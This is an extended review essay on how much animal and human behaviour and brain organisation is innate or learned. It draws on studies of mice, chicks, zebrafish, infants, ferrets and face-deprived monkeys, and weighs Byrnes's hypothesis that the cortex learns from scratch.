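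In *Evolution and Genetics of Precocious Burrowing Behavior in Peromyscus Mice*, Metz, Bedford and colleagues (2017) swapped pups between oldfield mice and deer mice, then gave each young mouse one chance to dig. Oldfield mice raised by deer mice still dug their own species' burrow. Eight of these 16 mice dug an escape tunnel, compared with 22 of 53 oldfield mice raised by their own parents. Deer mice raised by oldfield mice never dug one.

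Oldfield mice also start burrowing earlier than deer mice. They dug complete burrows from 17 days old, a week before they would normally be weaned, while deer mice did so only from 27 days. Greater strength can't explain this, because young oldfield mice are smaller than young deer mice and ran shorter distances on an exercise wheel.

Fostering after birth doesn't rule out an influence in the womb, but crosses between the species make one unlikely. Metz and colleagues bred 60 mice that were about three-quarters deer mouse and tested four places in their DNA. Of the mice with an oldfield version at one of these places, 65 percent dug early, compared with 39 percent of those without one. The mice with the oldfield version also dug longer tunnels as adults. All these mice came from the same kind of cross, so the difference probably comes from their DNA.

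It is less clear how much the mice inherit. Metz and colleagues suggest that the DNA may affect the motivation to dig. A stronger urge could make a mouse start digging sooner and dig for longer, and would require far less genetic information than a plan of the finished burrow. But a stronger urge doesn't obviously explain the escape tunnel.

Fostering experiments can also show when a behavior is learned. Harvard Magazine's *Sexual imprinting and speciation in deer mice* describes the same kind of swap between cotton mice and white-footed mice, two other members of the genus. Cotton mice that grew up with white-footed mice later mated with them. Among white-footed mice, foster parents influenced only the males. So a mouse can inherit its building style and learn whom to court.

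### The overhead shadow

A mouse that had to learn from experience to avoid hawks might be killed before it learned. Yilmaz and Meister (2013), in *Rapid Innate Defensive Responses of Mice to Looming Visual Stimuli*, put mice in a box with a screen for a ceiling and showed them a dark disc that grew tenfold in a quarter of a second, as an approaching bird would. Most ran to a shelter, some before the disc had finished growing, and the others froze. The mice did not flee within a second when shown a white disc, a shrinking disc, a disc that darkened without growing, or the expanding dark disc under the floor.

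The mice reacted the first time they saw the disc, but they were adults that had already had two or three months of ordinary vision. To test whether that experience mattered, Narushima, Agetsuma and Nabekura (2022), in *Development and experience-dependent modulation of the defensive behaviors of mice*, kept young mice in the dark for a week from the age of 21 days. These mice fled in 22 percent of trials and froze in 30 percent, while mice kept in lit boxes fled in 54 percent and froze in 8 percent. However, *Formation of the Looming-evoked Innate Defensive Response during Postnatal Development in Mice* (2022) reports that depriving mice of sensory input soon after birth made no significant difference.

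The timing may explain the disagreement, since Narushima and colleagues' mice spent their week in the dark later, just when fleeing normally becomes common. These mice still recognised a threat, but the week in the dark changed whether they ran or froze. Housing may also affect that choice, because Yilmaz and Meister's mice always fled at Harvard but sometimes froze at the California Institute of Technology. Mice also don't reliably avoid every kind of predator. In another experiment, only about half avoided a live rat.

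Natural selection can adjust the same choice. In *The neural basis of species-specific defensive behaviour in Peromyscus mice*, Baier, Reinhard and colleagues (2025) showed the expanding disc to the two species that dig different burrows. At medium contrast, 24 of 25 deer mice fled, compared with 6 of 28 oldfield mice. Running may be a better tactic in thick vegetation than in an open field, where it attracts attention.

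Both species detected the disc equally well, and the superior colliculus, in the midbrain, responded similarly in each. They differed in the dorsal periaqueductal grey, a nearby region that helps to start an escape. Stimulating its neurons with light made deer mice speed up, but not oldfield mice. Suppressing those neurons in deer mice delayed their escape to match the oldfield pattern. The evidence on all three questions is fairly good here. The behaviour is real and largely unlearned, and the species differ in how a midbrain circuit sets the threshold for running, which is a much smaller change than a new circuit.

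### Chicks in controlled worlds

Chicks can see and walk on the day they hatch, so experimenters can test them while controlling everything they have ever seen. Giorgio Vallortigara, Lucia Regolin and Fabio Marconato (2005) hatched chicks in darkness and then showed them animations made of a few points of light. The chicks were more likely to approach points that moved like the joints of a walking hen than points that moved at random or as one rigid shape. They were just as likely to approach points that moved like a walking cat. Chicks therefore seem to inherit a rough template for how animals move, with no details specific to their own mother.

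Chicks also seem to distinguish things that move by themselves from things that are pushed. Mascalzoni, Regolin and Vallortigara (2010) showed newly hatched chicks a film in which one object moved up to another and appeared to knock it into motion. The chicks later preferred the object that had started moving on its own. Self-started motion is a useful cue for animacy because animals, unlike stones, can start moving without a push.

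The results for objects are more mixed. Cinzia Chiandetti and Vallortigara (2011) let chicks become attached to a small object, which then disappeared behind one of two screens. When the screens differed in height, width or slant, the chicks looked behind the one that could have hidden the object. Even chicks that had never been able to touch the object did this, although they had already practised following it behind identical screens.

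Justin Wood (2013) raised chicks in chambers where the only object they saw was an image on a display, shown from a narrow range of angles. The chicks then recognised it from angles they had never seen. Later experiments by Wood and Samantha Wood found that chicks failed to develop this ability properly if the object they grew up with moved too fast or changed abruptly. The ability depends on smooth visual input, so although it looks like inborn knowledge of three-dimensional shape, chicks probably learn at least part of it very quickly, in their first days of life.

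### Zebrafish without nerve impulses

An animal hatched in darkness has nothing to see, but its neurons still fire. Dániel Barabási, Gregor Schuhknecht and Florian Engert (2024) tried to remove that activity too, in zebrafish larvae. When the whole scene around them moves, these larvae turn and swim to follow it, which keeps them from drifting away in a stream.

The researchers raised one group in complete darkness until the test, six days after fertilisation. Even in their first trial, these fish turned the right way 94 percent of the time. A second group developed in tricaine, an anaesthetic that blocks the sodium channels neurons need to fire. The treatment lasted from 36 hours after fertilisation, before spontaneous activity begins in the visual system, until the test four days later. The fish then recovered in clean water, kept in the dark so they could not practise.

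| Rearing | Time in clean water | Correct turns (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | not applicable | 96% |
| Darkness | not applicable | 95% |
| Anaesthetic | under 1 hour | 55% |
| Anaesthetic | 2 hours | 75% |
| Anaesthetic | 6 hours | 89% |
| Anaesthetic | 24 hours | 93% |

Random turning would score about 50 percent, so the fish were barely following the motion at first. The drug may still have been wearing off, or their newly active neurons may have been rapidly learning from spontaneous activity. To find out which, the researchers imaged the fishes' brains during recovery. If the circuits were learning, neurons should have responded to any movement at first and become selective for direction later. But the neurons were already selective when they began to respond. They took about 90 minutes to start responding, twice as long as in fish that had spent only an hour in the drug, which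 suggests that the drug took longer to clear after the longer exposure.

The fish had hunched backs and uninflated swim bladders, and even after a day's recovery they swam less than half as often as other fish. The lack of neural activity may have harmed the circuits that set the rhythm of swimming. Tricaine also didn't stop all communication between neurons, which could still release small amounts of chemical messengers and send slower calcium signals. The experiment therefore shows that a circuit for following visual motion can form without nerve impulses, but not that it can form without any signalling.

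It is less clear how far this applies to mammals. A larval zebrafish has roughly 100,000 neurons and no neocortex, and almost every larva needs the same motion-following reflex. Mouse embryos genetically altered to block the release of chemical messengers still develop anatomically normal brains, but they die at birth, so nobody can test what those brains could do. Barabási, Schuhknecht and Engert also reinterpret the classic evidence for the role of experience. When experimenters sew one of a kitten's eyes shut, the open eye takes over much of the visual cortex, but when they sew both shut, the cortex stays much closer to normal. Much of the damage from closing one eye therefore seems to come from unequal competition between the eyes.

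Memory circuits may depend on activity more than reflexes do. Dolan (2026), in *Neuroscientists discover the brain's memory center starts full and prunes itself down*, describes a circuit in the hippocampus, a region that stores memories. The circuit begins with an excess of seemingly random connections and loses many of them as the animal grows. Oleksyn, in *Why the Brain Starts with “Too Much” to Build Memories*, compares experience to the chisel that removes them. But the loss of connections with age doesn't by itself show that experience causes it, since development might prune them on its own schedule.

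### Assembly, updating and tuning

In a 2025 paper in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience*, Barabási, André Ferreira Castro and Engert proposed a general theory of how neural circuits form through assembly, updating and tuning. Genes direct assembly, which they think supplies most of the knowledge an animal needs from day to day. Updating happens when an animal learns something really new from one or a few events. They think these "eureka moments" are powerful but rare. Tuning is continuous and mostly keeps existing circuits stable and calibrated. On this theory, constant changes in synapses are poor evidence that an animal is constantly acquiring knowledge.

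They claim that even a human brain could be hardwired, while conceding that humans are outliers in how much they learn. In *Innate or Earned?*, a summary for Harvard's department of molecular and cellular biology, Barabási gives reasons why people overrate learning. Human brains finish developing after birth, so an ability that merely matures late can look learned. Language and a rich memory for facts also make it seem that all knowledge comes from experience.

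The point about late maturation is a good one, because a skill that first appears at six months may simply have matured on schedule. Researchers can distinguish this from learning only by changing the infant's experience in an experiment. The claim about hardwiring is much weaker. Compact wiring rules might in principle produce a very capable human brain, but that is no evidence that they produced ours. Children learn whichever language surrounds them and add new words almost daily for years, so updating can hardly be rare in humans. The theory fits the behaviour of fish larvae, and human behaviour that resembles it, better than it fits the abilities that set humans apart.

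### Practice before experience

Assembly and learning overlap when a young brain generates its own signals. *the brain that builds itself* describes a loop in which immature circuits produce activity, the activity adds and removes synapses, and the altered circuits then produce different activity.

The best-known example is retinal waves, bursts of firing that sweep across the retina before the eyes can see. Xinxin Ge, Michael Crair and colleagues (2021) found that shortly before a mouse opens its eyes, the waves tend to travel in the direction the scenery will seem to move when the mouse walks forward. When the researchers disrupted this bias, neurons in the superior colliculus were less selective for the direction of motion once the eyes had opened, so the waves had in effect given the visual system practice at detecting motion before the mouse could see.

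Human brain tissue can produce orderly activity without eyes or a body. Tjitse van der Molen, Tal Sharf and colleagues (2025) recorded from brain organoids grown from human stem cells. During spontaneous bursts, some neurons fired in a consistent order while others fired more flexibly. The same mixture appeared in mouse organoids and in slices of newborn mouse cortex. It did not appear when the researchers separated cortical cells and let them reconnect in a dish, so it seems to depend on how the tissue grows. These firing sequences are not knowledge, because the organoid has never had anything to represent, but they could be a framework that later experience fills in.

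Whether the result of such activity counts as innate or learned depends on the purpose of the distinction. The mechanism looks like learning, because firing neurons strengthen and weaken synapses. But if a mouse's retina produces the right pattern because of its genes, then natural selection produced both the pattern and the circuits that change in response to it. If the purpose is to separate the contributions of selection and individual experience, the result should be credited to selection.

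Sleep twitches are harder to classify as innate or learned. Infant rats twitch thousands of times a day, and Mark Blumberg has argued that feedback from their moving limbs helps the brain map the body. Genes produce the twitches, but the feedback reflects the limbs the animal has, including any accidents of growth. The genome didn't have to contain that information, so this looks more like learning, even though the animal's own nervous system starts the twitching.

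### What human newborns look at

Researchers can't raise babies in controlled conditions, so they test them very young. Mark Johnson, John Morton and colleagues (1991) moved head-shaped boards in front of babies in their first hour of life. The babies' eyes followed a board with a simple drawing of a face further than one with the features scrambled. Zador cites newborns' ability to tell faces apart, and the response to faces of monkeys that have never seen one, as a sign that evolution supplies the framework for face perception and experience fills in the individual faces.

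The framework could be very simple. Chiara Turati, Francesca Simion and colleagues found in 2002 that newborns also prefer patterns with more elements in the upper half, even when these look nothing like a face. This preference would usually lead a baby to look at faces, and would take much less genetic information to specify than a detailed template.

Vincent Reid and colleagues (2017) tried to rule out learning after birth by shining patterns of three dots through the mother's abdomen in late pregnancy. They reported that fetuses turned more often towards dots arranged like two eyes and a mouth than towards the same pattern upside down. Anne Scheel and colleagues criticised the methods, partly because nobody could be sure what pattern reached the fetus through the mother's tissue. The preference is much better established in newborns than in fetuses.

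Claims that newborns can imitate have held up much less well. Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported in 1977 that infants two to three weeks old copied adults who stuck out their tongues, opened their mouths or moved their fingers, and they later reported similar results in newborns. If this is right, babies can match a face they see to their own, which they have never seen. That would be hard to explain by learning and would contradict Cecilia Heyes's theory that children learn to imitate.

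Janine Oostenbroek, Virginia Slaughter and colleagues (2016) tested 106 infants for imitation at one, three, six and nine weeks, using many more control actions than earlier researchers. The infants were no more likely to produce a gesture after seeing it than after seeing other things. Meltzoff and colleagues reanalysed the data and argued that the infants did imitate tongue protrusion. But babies also stick out their tongues when something excites them. Susan Jones got four-week-olds to do it more by playing bursts of music, without showing them the gesture.

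Jacqueline Davis and colleagues (2021) combined 336 results from experiments on newborn imitation. The average effect favoured imitation and was sizeable, but it varied greatly between studies. The variation was explained by which research group did the work, but not by differences in method. Either some groups know how to bring out a fragile ability, or flexible choices in collecting and analysing data have produced a false effect. Newborn imitation is too uncertain to support any theory of what evolution built in until laboratories on both sides of the debate get the same result with an agreed method.

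### Core knowledge

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that infants are born with several systems of core knowledge, which represent objects, places, numbers, shapes, agents that act for a purpose, and social partners. Each system is limited but abstract. The object system, for instance, represents things as solid bodies that move as a whole and continue to exist when hidden. Later learning combines and extends these systems.

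Most of the evidence comes from measuring how long infants look, on the assumption that they look longer at what they don't expect. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung backwards towards a box. The infants looked longer when the screen seemed to pass through the space the box occupied than when it stopped. Susan Rivera and colleagues objected in 1999 that infants also look longer at the larger swing when there is no box, perhaps because they like movement. The original experiment controlled for this by placing the box out of the screen's path, so the objection weakens the finding but does not refute it.

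Five-month-olds have also had time to learn a great deal, and results from newborns are less consistent. When a rod moves behind a block that hides only its middle, four-month-olds seem to see one rod. Alan Slater and colleagues (1990) found that newborns respond as if they see two pieces. Eloisa Valenza and colleagues (2006) then got newborns to see a single object by using jerky motion, which newborns' eyes can detect more easily. The newborns in the earlier study may therefore have failed because of poor eyesight rather than a lack of knowledge, so negative results at this age are hard to interpret.

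The best evidence from newborns concerns number. Véronique Izard, Spelke and colleagues (2009) played babies, on average two days old, sequences of either 4 or 12 sounds while showing them pictures of 4 or 12 shapes. The babies looked longer when the numbers matched. They also distinguished 6 from 18, but not 4 from 8, so they apparently have only a rough sense of quantity. The samples were small, and the result deserves a large replication by independent laboratories.

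A large replication failed to support one claim about infants' social knowledge. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported that infants of six and ten months who watched a puppet show preferred a character that helped another up a hill over one that pushed it down. ManyBabies, an international collaboration of infant laboratories, repeated the experiment in 37 laboratories with infants between about five and ten months old. Only 49 percent chose the helper, about what chance would produce. The collaboration used animated films instead of puppets, which may have affected the result, but an inborn tendency to judge character ought to appear with either. The failure is a reason to be less confident in any single striking result with infants, but it doesn't refute the claims about core knowledge of objects or number, which rest on other experiments.

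### Which part of the brain is moving the baby?

Even a reliable finding may reveal little about the cortex. In 2023 Blumberg and Karen Adolph pointed out that psychologists have to infer what infants know from movements such as glances, head turns and reaching. The cortex doesn't control these movements at birth and gains control slowly over the first year and beyond. Until then, the brainstem, including the midbrain, mainly controls them. Blumberg and Adolph conclude that newborn behaviour is weak evidence for adult-like thought, and that researchers should take the abilities of older brain regions more seriously.

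Their argument fits the preference for faces. Simion and colleagues found in 1998 that newborns viewing with one eye preferred a face-like pattern in the outer half of the visual field but not in the half nearer the nose. The outer half has stronger connections to the superior colliculus, part of the midbrain, so this result suggests that the midbrain directs the baby's gaze, much as it directs a mouse's escape. The argument also applies to tongue protrusion, if that is a feeding-related brainstem rhythm that excitement happens to trigger.

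But brain regions other than the one that moves the eyes may also have analysed the scene. *The Mouse Superior Colliculus* describes experiments in which signals from the visual cortex to the superior colliculus were enough to make a mouse stop moving. If a newborn's cortex can influence the midbrain in a similar way, a glance could reflect something the cortex has detected, even though the cortex can't move the eyes by itself. Blumberg and Adolph's argument is also weaker for older infants. By five or six months, when infants pass many of Spelke's tests, the cortex has begun to control their movements, but they have also had months to learn.

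## Does the cerebral cortex start without knowledge?

If the brainstem produces most of what a newborn does, the cortex might do nothing useful at first. Byrnes thinks most of the brain starts this way. In the January 2026 revision of *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, he proposes that the cortex, striatum and cerebellum learn from scratch, while the hypothalamus and brainstem do not. The striatum is a cluster of structures under the cortex that helps select actions. The hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, regulates hunger, thirst and other basic needs.

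Byrnes groups the hippocampus and part of the amygdala with the cortex, so his learning regions make up more than 90 percent of the brain by volume. An earlier version of the essay gave 96 percent, but he has since removed the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex, and a smaller structure called the pallidum from the group. He would not be surprised by other minor exceptions.

He claims that, until an animal has learned something, signals from these regions help it no more often than random signals would. He compares the whole cortex to a memory system, which is very useful but can't help an animal until it has past events to recall.

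### What the hypothesis allows

Even a cortex that learns from scratch inherits its learning rules and wiring, so it isn't a blank slate. Natural selection can also, in effect, determine some of what it learns. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem has evolved to recognize a good song but not to produce one. Another part of the bird's brain could learn, by trial and error, to sing a song that the brainstem recognizes as good.

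The hypothesis is also more specific than the idea that the brain is plastic, which means only that experience can change it in lasting ways. One circuit in the mouse hypothalamus makes a mouse more aggressive the more fights it has won, and Byrnes compares this to a single counter in a computer program. The superior colliculus can realign its maps of sights, sounds and eye movements when an animal wears prism glasses, which he guesses might take as few as eight adjustable numbers. A system that learns from scratch may adjust millions of numbers, and would probably work better if it were larger. His view is therefore compatible with plasticity in the brainstem, and gets little support from plasticity in the cortex.

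Byrnes offers four lines of evidence. He is most persuaded by how often assuming the hypothesis leads him to satisfying explanations for facts about psychology and the brain. This should persuade other people much less, since a flexible theory can explain a great deal whether or not it is true. His second line of evidence is that the brainstem controls most newborn behaviour. But newborns would behave in much the same way if the cortex contained knowledge it could not yet express. The other two concern the structure of the cortex.

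### One algorithm for the whole cortex

Different areas of the neocortex look much alike under a microscope. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that they all perform the same basic operation, and that an area's function depends mainly on its connections. Under this hypothesis, known as cortical uniformity, the visual cortex handles vision because it receives signals from the eyes.

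Few people believe literally that the cerebral cortex starts without knowledge. Cortical areas differ in the thickness and number of their layers, and Byrnes cites a map that distinguishes 180 areas. He thinks they run one algorithm with different settings, and points out that the three-layered cortex found in some older parts of the brain changes gradually into the six-layered neocortex. Two unrelated algorithms could not blend in this way, because a program halfway between one that sorts lists and one that solves logic puzzles would do neither.

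If every area of the cortex runs a similar algorithm, something else has to explain why adults use one area for vision and another for language. Byrnes says the difference comes from learning. Engineers can train one type of network, the transformer, to produce text, images or robot movements, depending on the data they give it. Byrnes cannot see how the cortex could be uniform without learning from scratch.

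However, areas of the cortex could run the same algorithm but start with different connection strengths, as two copies of a neural network can start from different saved weights. So the cortex's uniformity makes it easier to believe that it learns its functions, but doesn't show that it starts without them. The small size of the genome doesn't rule out useful starting strengths, because compact rules can produce them, as in Shuvaev and colleagues' compressed networks.

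### Random mixing

Byrnes's last argument depends on a type of circuit that performs pattern separation and appears in several parts of the brain. Suppose an animal has to use signals about smells, places and the time of day to predict where it will find food.

The signals first reach tiny neurons called granule cells. Each granule cell receives a small, random set of the signals and fires only when enough of them are active together. One might respond to a fruity smell in the evening, and another to the same smell beside a river. There are far more granule cells than incoming signals, so a few will respond to useful combinations by chance. Two similar situations will also activate largely different sets of cells, which makes the situations easier to tell apart.

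The next layer of neurons learns which granule cells to rely on. It strengthens connections from cells that were active before the animal found food, but not from the others. Only this layer has to learn. Byrnes thinks evolution might favour the arrangement for that reason, because passing corrections back through several layers would be much harder for real neurons than for artificial networks.

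If chance determines which granule cell responds to which combination, the "fruit in the evening" cell is a different one in every animal, so no inherited wiring rule can connect it to the right place. The next layer's output is therefore useless until the animal has learned, and selection can't improve the starting point, however strongly it favours a head start.

Byrnes finds these circuits in the cerebellum, the hippocampus, an input layer of many areas of neocortex, and the fruit fly's brain. The best evidence that the mixing is random is that genetically identical flies have different connections in these circuits. For mammals, he relies partly on the size of the genome. The cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, so the genome's six billion bits come to about an eighth of a bit per cell, far too little to list the connections. But a short rule could still specify them, so this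 argument is weaker than the one from flies.

A commenter on Byrnes's essay accepted his argument for the cerebellum and the fly, but not for the cortex. Sensory areas of cortex contain orderly maps, so neighbouring cells in the input layer respond to similar things. A neuron that takes signals from a random few of these neighbours will receive much the same information whichever ones it gets, and natural selection could build useful wiring on that basis. The commenter added that connections from the input layer are not random anyway, at least in mature animals.

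The critic also pointed out that some neurons in the visual cortex respond to lines at particular angles even in animals with their eyelids sewn shut. Byrnes asked whether this would happen without retinal waves, which the cortex could use as practice data. The critic replied that blocking the waves badly disrupts the visual cortex. But when experimenters silenced spontaneous activity in the ferrets, the animals still developed such neurons, so the visual cortex seems to start with some unlearned structure suited to seeing.

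Byrnes could count this structure as architecture, like the inductive bias of a convolutional network. An edge detector also doesn't help an animal until a later stage uses its output to guide behaviour. This defence is fair, but it shows that architecture can be hard to distinguish from knowledge.

More generally, the critic doubted that each animal would still have to learn about edges, since edges have been part of the visual world for as long as animals have had eyes. Hinton and Nowlan's simulation suggests a partial answer. When every animal learns something quickly, there is little selection pressure to make it innate.

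### Seeing with the auditory cortex

If cortical areas are general learners, one area should be able to learn from another's input. In the 1980s the neuroscientist Mriganka Sur and his colleagues began testing this in ferrets, which are born with very immature brains. They operated on newborns so that fibres from the retina grew into the part of the thalamus that normally passes sound signals to the auditory cortex.

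The auditory cortex usually contains a one-dimensional map of sound frequency, from low to high. *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex* reports that the rewired ferrets had a two-dimensional map of the visual field there instead. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, found that neurons that responded most to lines at the same angle clustered together, much as they do in the visual cortex.

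In 2000 Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur tested whether the animals could use this input. They rewired one side of the brain, trained the ferrets to respond differently to lights and sounds, and then showed them lights in the part of the visual field that only the rewired pathway could detect. The ferrets responded as they had been trained to respond to lights, not sounds. They could also tell coarse stripes from finer ones, although their vision through this pathway was less sharp than normal. When the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets largely lost the ability to respond to these lights.

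Many neuroscientists treat the experiment as the classic example of one part of the brain taking over the work of another. Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, argue that no such takeover happens, in these ferrets or elsewhere. They use "reorganisation" only when an area receives a new kind of input, performs a computation it could not perform before, and uses the result in behaviour. In their view, the ferrets' auditory cortex met the first condition only because a surgeon rerouted the nerves, and it didn't clearly meet the others. Detecting a light requires only a general ability to detect signals, and the ferrets never had to use their new map of angles.

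That is a little too dismissive, since the stripe test requires telling patterns apart, which takes more than detecting light. Makin and Krakauer's main point is stronger. They think the auditory cortex could handle vision because the auditory and visual cortex already process their inputs in similar ways, as Sur's group had also suggested. It is not known whether visual input would have worked in the prefrontal cortex, which is organised differently.

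This reply hardly counts against Byrnes, because uniformity predicts a shared way of processing, at least in the sensory areas. The ferret results are evidence against the view that the auditory cortex comes with detailed wiring that suits it only for sound. But they don't show that a normal auditory cortex starts with no knowledge of sound, because surgery on the first day of life may have prevented inborn structure from forming.

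### The visual cortex of blind people

In people blind from birth, the visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille, listen to speech or do arithmetic. In one experiment, blind people made twice as many errors reading Braille when researchers used magnetic pulses to disrupt activity in the visual cortex. That suggests the visual cortex had learned to help with reading by touch.

Makin and Krakauer are unconvinced, and conclude that blindness strengthens inputs and abilities that were already there. Pulses over the visual cortex disrupted reading more than pulses over the area that receives touch signals from the reading hand, which would be odd if the visual cortex were only helping with touch. The effects of such pulses also spread to other parts of the brain. Many areas known as visual respond to other senses in sighted people. The area that responds to written words also becomes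 active when sighted people learn to read Braille with their fingers, and an area that responds to the sight of body parts responds in blind people to body parts they touch.

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness*, consider Makin and Krakauer's criteria reasonable for reorganisation in the strict sense, but doubt that stronger existing inputs can explain the results for language and arithmetic. In people blind from birth, the visual cortex responds more to sentences with complex grammar and to harder sums, and people with stronger responses do better on tests of grammar. Analysing grammar is very different from anything the visual cortex is known to do in sighted people. Several of these responses are also weaker in people who lost their sight as adults, as one would expect if the signals an area receives early in life help determine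 its function.

The layout of the visual cortex is much more stable than its function, which depends heavily on the signals it receives. Xiao and colleagues describe scans of people born without eyes in which patterns of activity within the visual cortex still followed the map of the visual field. These people have never seen anything, so they seem to have inherited the map.

Children who gain sight are harder for Byrnes to explain. Some children born with dense cataracts have had them removed as late as age 12. Makin and Krakauer report that these children see something immediately and are susceptible to visual illusions, including one in which converging lines make two equal bars look different in length. People often attribute this illusion to long experience of perspective, which the children did not have. But some light may have reached their eyes before surgery, and they had spent years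 judging lengths by touch. The illusion might also be a side effect of how the visual system processes neighbouring lines, rather than of knowledge about distance.

### Maps before sight

Genes begin to divide up the cortex before signals arrive from the senses. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* (Arcaro and Livingstone, 2024) describes how the levels of certain proteins, including Emx2 and Pax6, change gradually across the embryonic cortex. These gradients determine where the areas for vision, hearing and movement will form, and altering them in experiments distorts the layout. The map within each area then forms in much the same way as the one in the superior colliculus.

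By birth the maps cover much of the cortex. In *A hierarchical, retinotopic proto-organization of the primate visual system at birth*, Arcaro and Livingstone (2017) studied newborn macaques using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. The visual areas already contained maps of the visual field and were connected in much the same hierarchy as in adults. This was true even in the inferior temporal cortex, which did not yet have the patches that respond mainly to faces or to scenes in adult monkeys. In *The building blocks of vision*, Ayzenberg and Arcaro found a similar hierarchy in human newborns.

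A map of the visual field can influence what an area learns without containing that knowledge. Neurons for the centre of the visual field receive signals from small regions and tend to prefer small, curved shapes, while neurons for the edges prefer large shapes with straight lines. Arcaro and Livingstone argue that this is why face patches always form in roughly the same place. Faces are full of small curves, and monkeys look straight at them, so seeing faces mostly affects the part of the map that deals with the centre. Buildings and landscapes extend to the edges of vision and affect a different part.

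Reading is the best example, because selection can't have produced an area for it. The patch of cortex that responds to written words is in much the same place in everyone who can read, and people who never learned to read don't have it. Zeynep Saygin, Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues (2016) scanned children at age five, before they could read, and again at eight. The patch was missing from the first scans, but the cortex's connections at five predicted where it would appear in each child.

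Other unnatural categories also occupy predictable places in the brain. Arcaro and Livingstone trained young monkeys to tell human symbols apart, and the monkeys developed patches for them in consistent locations. Adults who played a lot of Pokémon as children have a region that responds to the game's characters. These cases show that an inherited layout and shared experience can put a function in the same place in everyone's brain. Psychologists who believe in inborn mental modules often cite this consistency as evidence for them.

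### Monkeys that never saw a face

Faces are a stronger test because selection had tens of millions of years to build in knowledge of them. In a 2017 experiment, Livingstone, Arcaro and colleagues raised macaques without letting them see faces. According to Harvard Medical School's *Face Value*, the carers wore welding masks while they bottle-fed the monkeys, played with them and cuddled them. Dividers blocked each monkey's view of the others in the room, which it could still hear and smell.

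Scans showed that these monkeys had no face patches, but they had patches for hands, bodies and scenes in the usual places, and their maps of the visual field were normal. They looked mostly at hands, whereas ordinary monkeys look at faces. When they later lived among monkeys and people with visible faces, their face patches never became as strong as those of monkeys raised normally.

This is the best evidence so far for separating inborn layout from inborn knowledge, because the layout developed without any experience of faces but the response to faces did not. However, an inborn face area could have withered from lack of use, so Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017) conclude in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-domain formation* that experience is necessary for the "formation (or maintenance)" of these patches. The scans of younger monkeys make withering less likely. Arcaro and Livingstone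 report that ordinary infants showed no patches selective for still pictures of faces until about 200 days after birth, although individual neurons responded to faces by five and a half weeks.

Other experiments suggest that monkeys inherit some interest in faces. *Face processing in animal models* describes Japanese macaques that saw no faces for several months and still preferred pictures of faces to other things. This conflicts with the behaviour of the monkeys raised by masked carers, and nobody has fully explained the difference. The finding could still fit Byrnes's hypothesis, since a crude preference in the midbrain could make an infant look at faces, which would let the cortex learn about them.

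Even if the cortex responds to faces before any experience of them, the response might not show inborn knowledge. In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) removed every picture containing a face from an image-recognition network's training data. The network still developed units that responded selectively to faces, although less selectively than usual, and it could still tell faces apart. Features it learned from other objects presumably suited faces too. A test for inborn knowledge therefore has to rule out learning from both faces and objects with similar features.

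### Two-month-olds in the scanner

Researchers can't raise human infants without letting them see faces, but they can scan infants' brains. *Social Origins of Cortical Face Areas* (2018) describes scans of infants aged four to six months. The regions that respond most to faces in adults already responded more to films of faces than to films of natural scenes. Arcaro and Livingstone object that the films differed in movement and other simple visual features. In infant monkeys they found the same preference for faces over scenes, but a preference for faces over objects appeared only later.

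Rhodri Cusack's group in Dublin has since scanned many more infants, at much younger ages. *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex* (O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) reports usable scans from 101 awake infants at about two months old and from 44 at nine months. The infants saw three pictures from each of 12 categories, such as cats, trees and shopping trolleys. The researchers measured how similar the patterns of brain activity were for each pair of pictures.

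If a brain region distinguishes cats from trees, two pictures of cats should produce more similar patterns of activity there than a picture of a cat and a picture of a tree. This was already true in two-month-old infants in the ventral visual cortex, the area on the underside of the brain where adults recognise objects. It remained true after the researchers accounted for the objects' size, colour and shape. The region also distinguished living from non-living things. The correlation between its activity and that distinction was 0.20 at two months, 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults, where 1 is a perfect match.

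Another object area, on the side of the brain, showed no sign of categories at either infant age. This area normally comes earlier in visual processing, so O'Doherty and colleagues conclude that the infant brain doesn't simply build categories stage by stage from simple features.

A two-month-old is old enough to have learned from experience. Byrnes estimates that an infant of three months has been awake for about four million seconds. O'Doherty and colleagues also compared the scans with artificial networks and found that a network trained on photographs matched the infants' brain activity better than the same network before training. A network trained without labels did too, which matters because nobody had told the infants what the pictures showed. A system can therefore learn categories of this kind just by looking.

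That doesn't show that the infants learned the categories. O'Doherty and colleagues leave the question open, but suspect that experience isn't the whole explanation, because two-month-olds have blurred vision and see colour poorly. Scans from the first few days of life would be more informative, because categories already present then would be much harder to attribute to visual experience. Even then, distinct activity patterns would not contradict Byrnes unless the infant could use them for something.

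### Losing language areas early

Most adults rely mainly on the left hemisphere for language. But Makin and Krakauer describe children who had a stroke in the left hemisphere around the time of birth and later performed normally on language tests. These children process language in the right hemisphere, in areas that mirror the usual ones on the left. The same is true of a person born without a left temporal lobe. These cases suggest that grammar doesn't depend on an inborn circuit that exists only in the left hemisphere.

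These cases count heavily against a grammar circuit confined to the left hemisphere. They are much weaker evidence about whether the cortex in general starts without knowledge, because language moved to the region most like the one that was lost. The right hemisphere is already active during language in ordinary adults, though less than the left, and Makin and Krakauer conclude that it had the capacity from the start. Natural selection could have produced two copies of an inborn language system or two similar regions ready to learn language, and in either case a child could manage with one.

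Recovery is also more limited than it should be if the cortex were completely general. Most children who have a stroke around birth are left with lasting disabilities. Some studies found that damage to either hemisphere delayed or impaired language, so the right hemisphere probably contributes to language development even in healthy children. Adults who lose the left-hemisphere language areas recover much less than infants do. This could be because a learning system becomes less flexible with age, or because an inborn system gradually becomes committed to one side as the brain develops.

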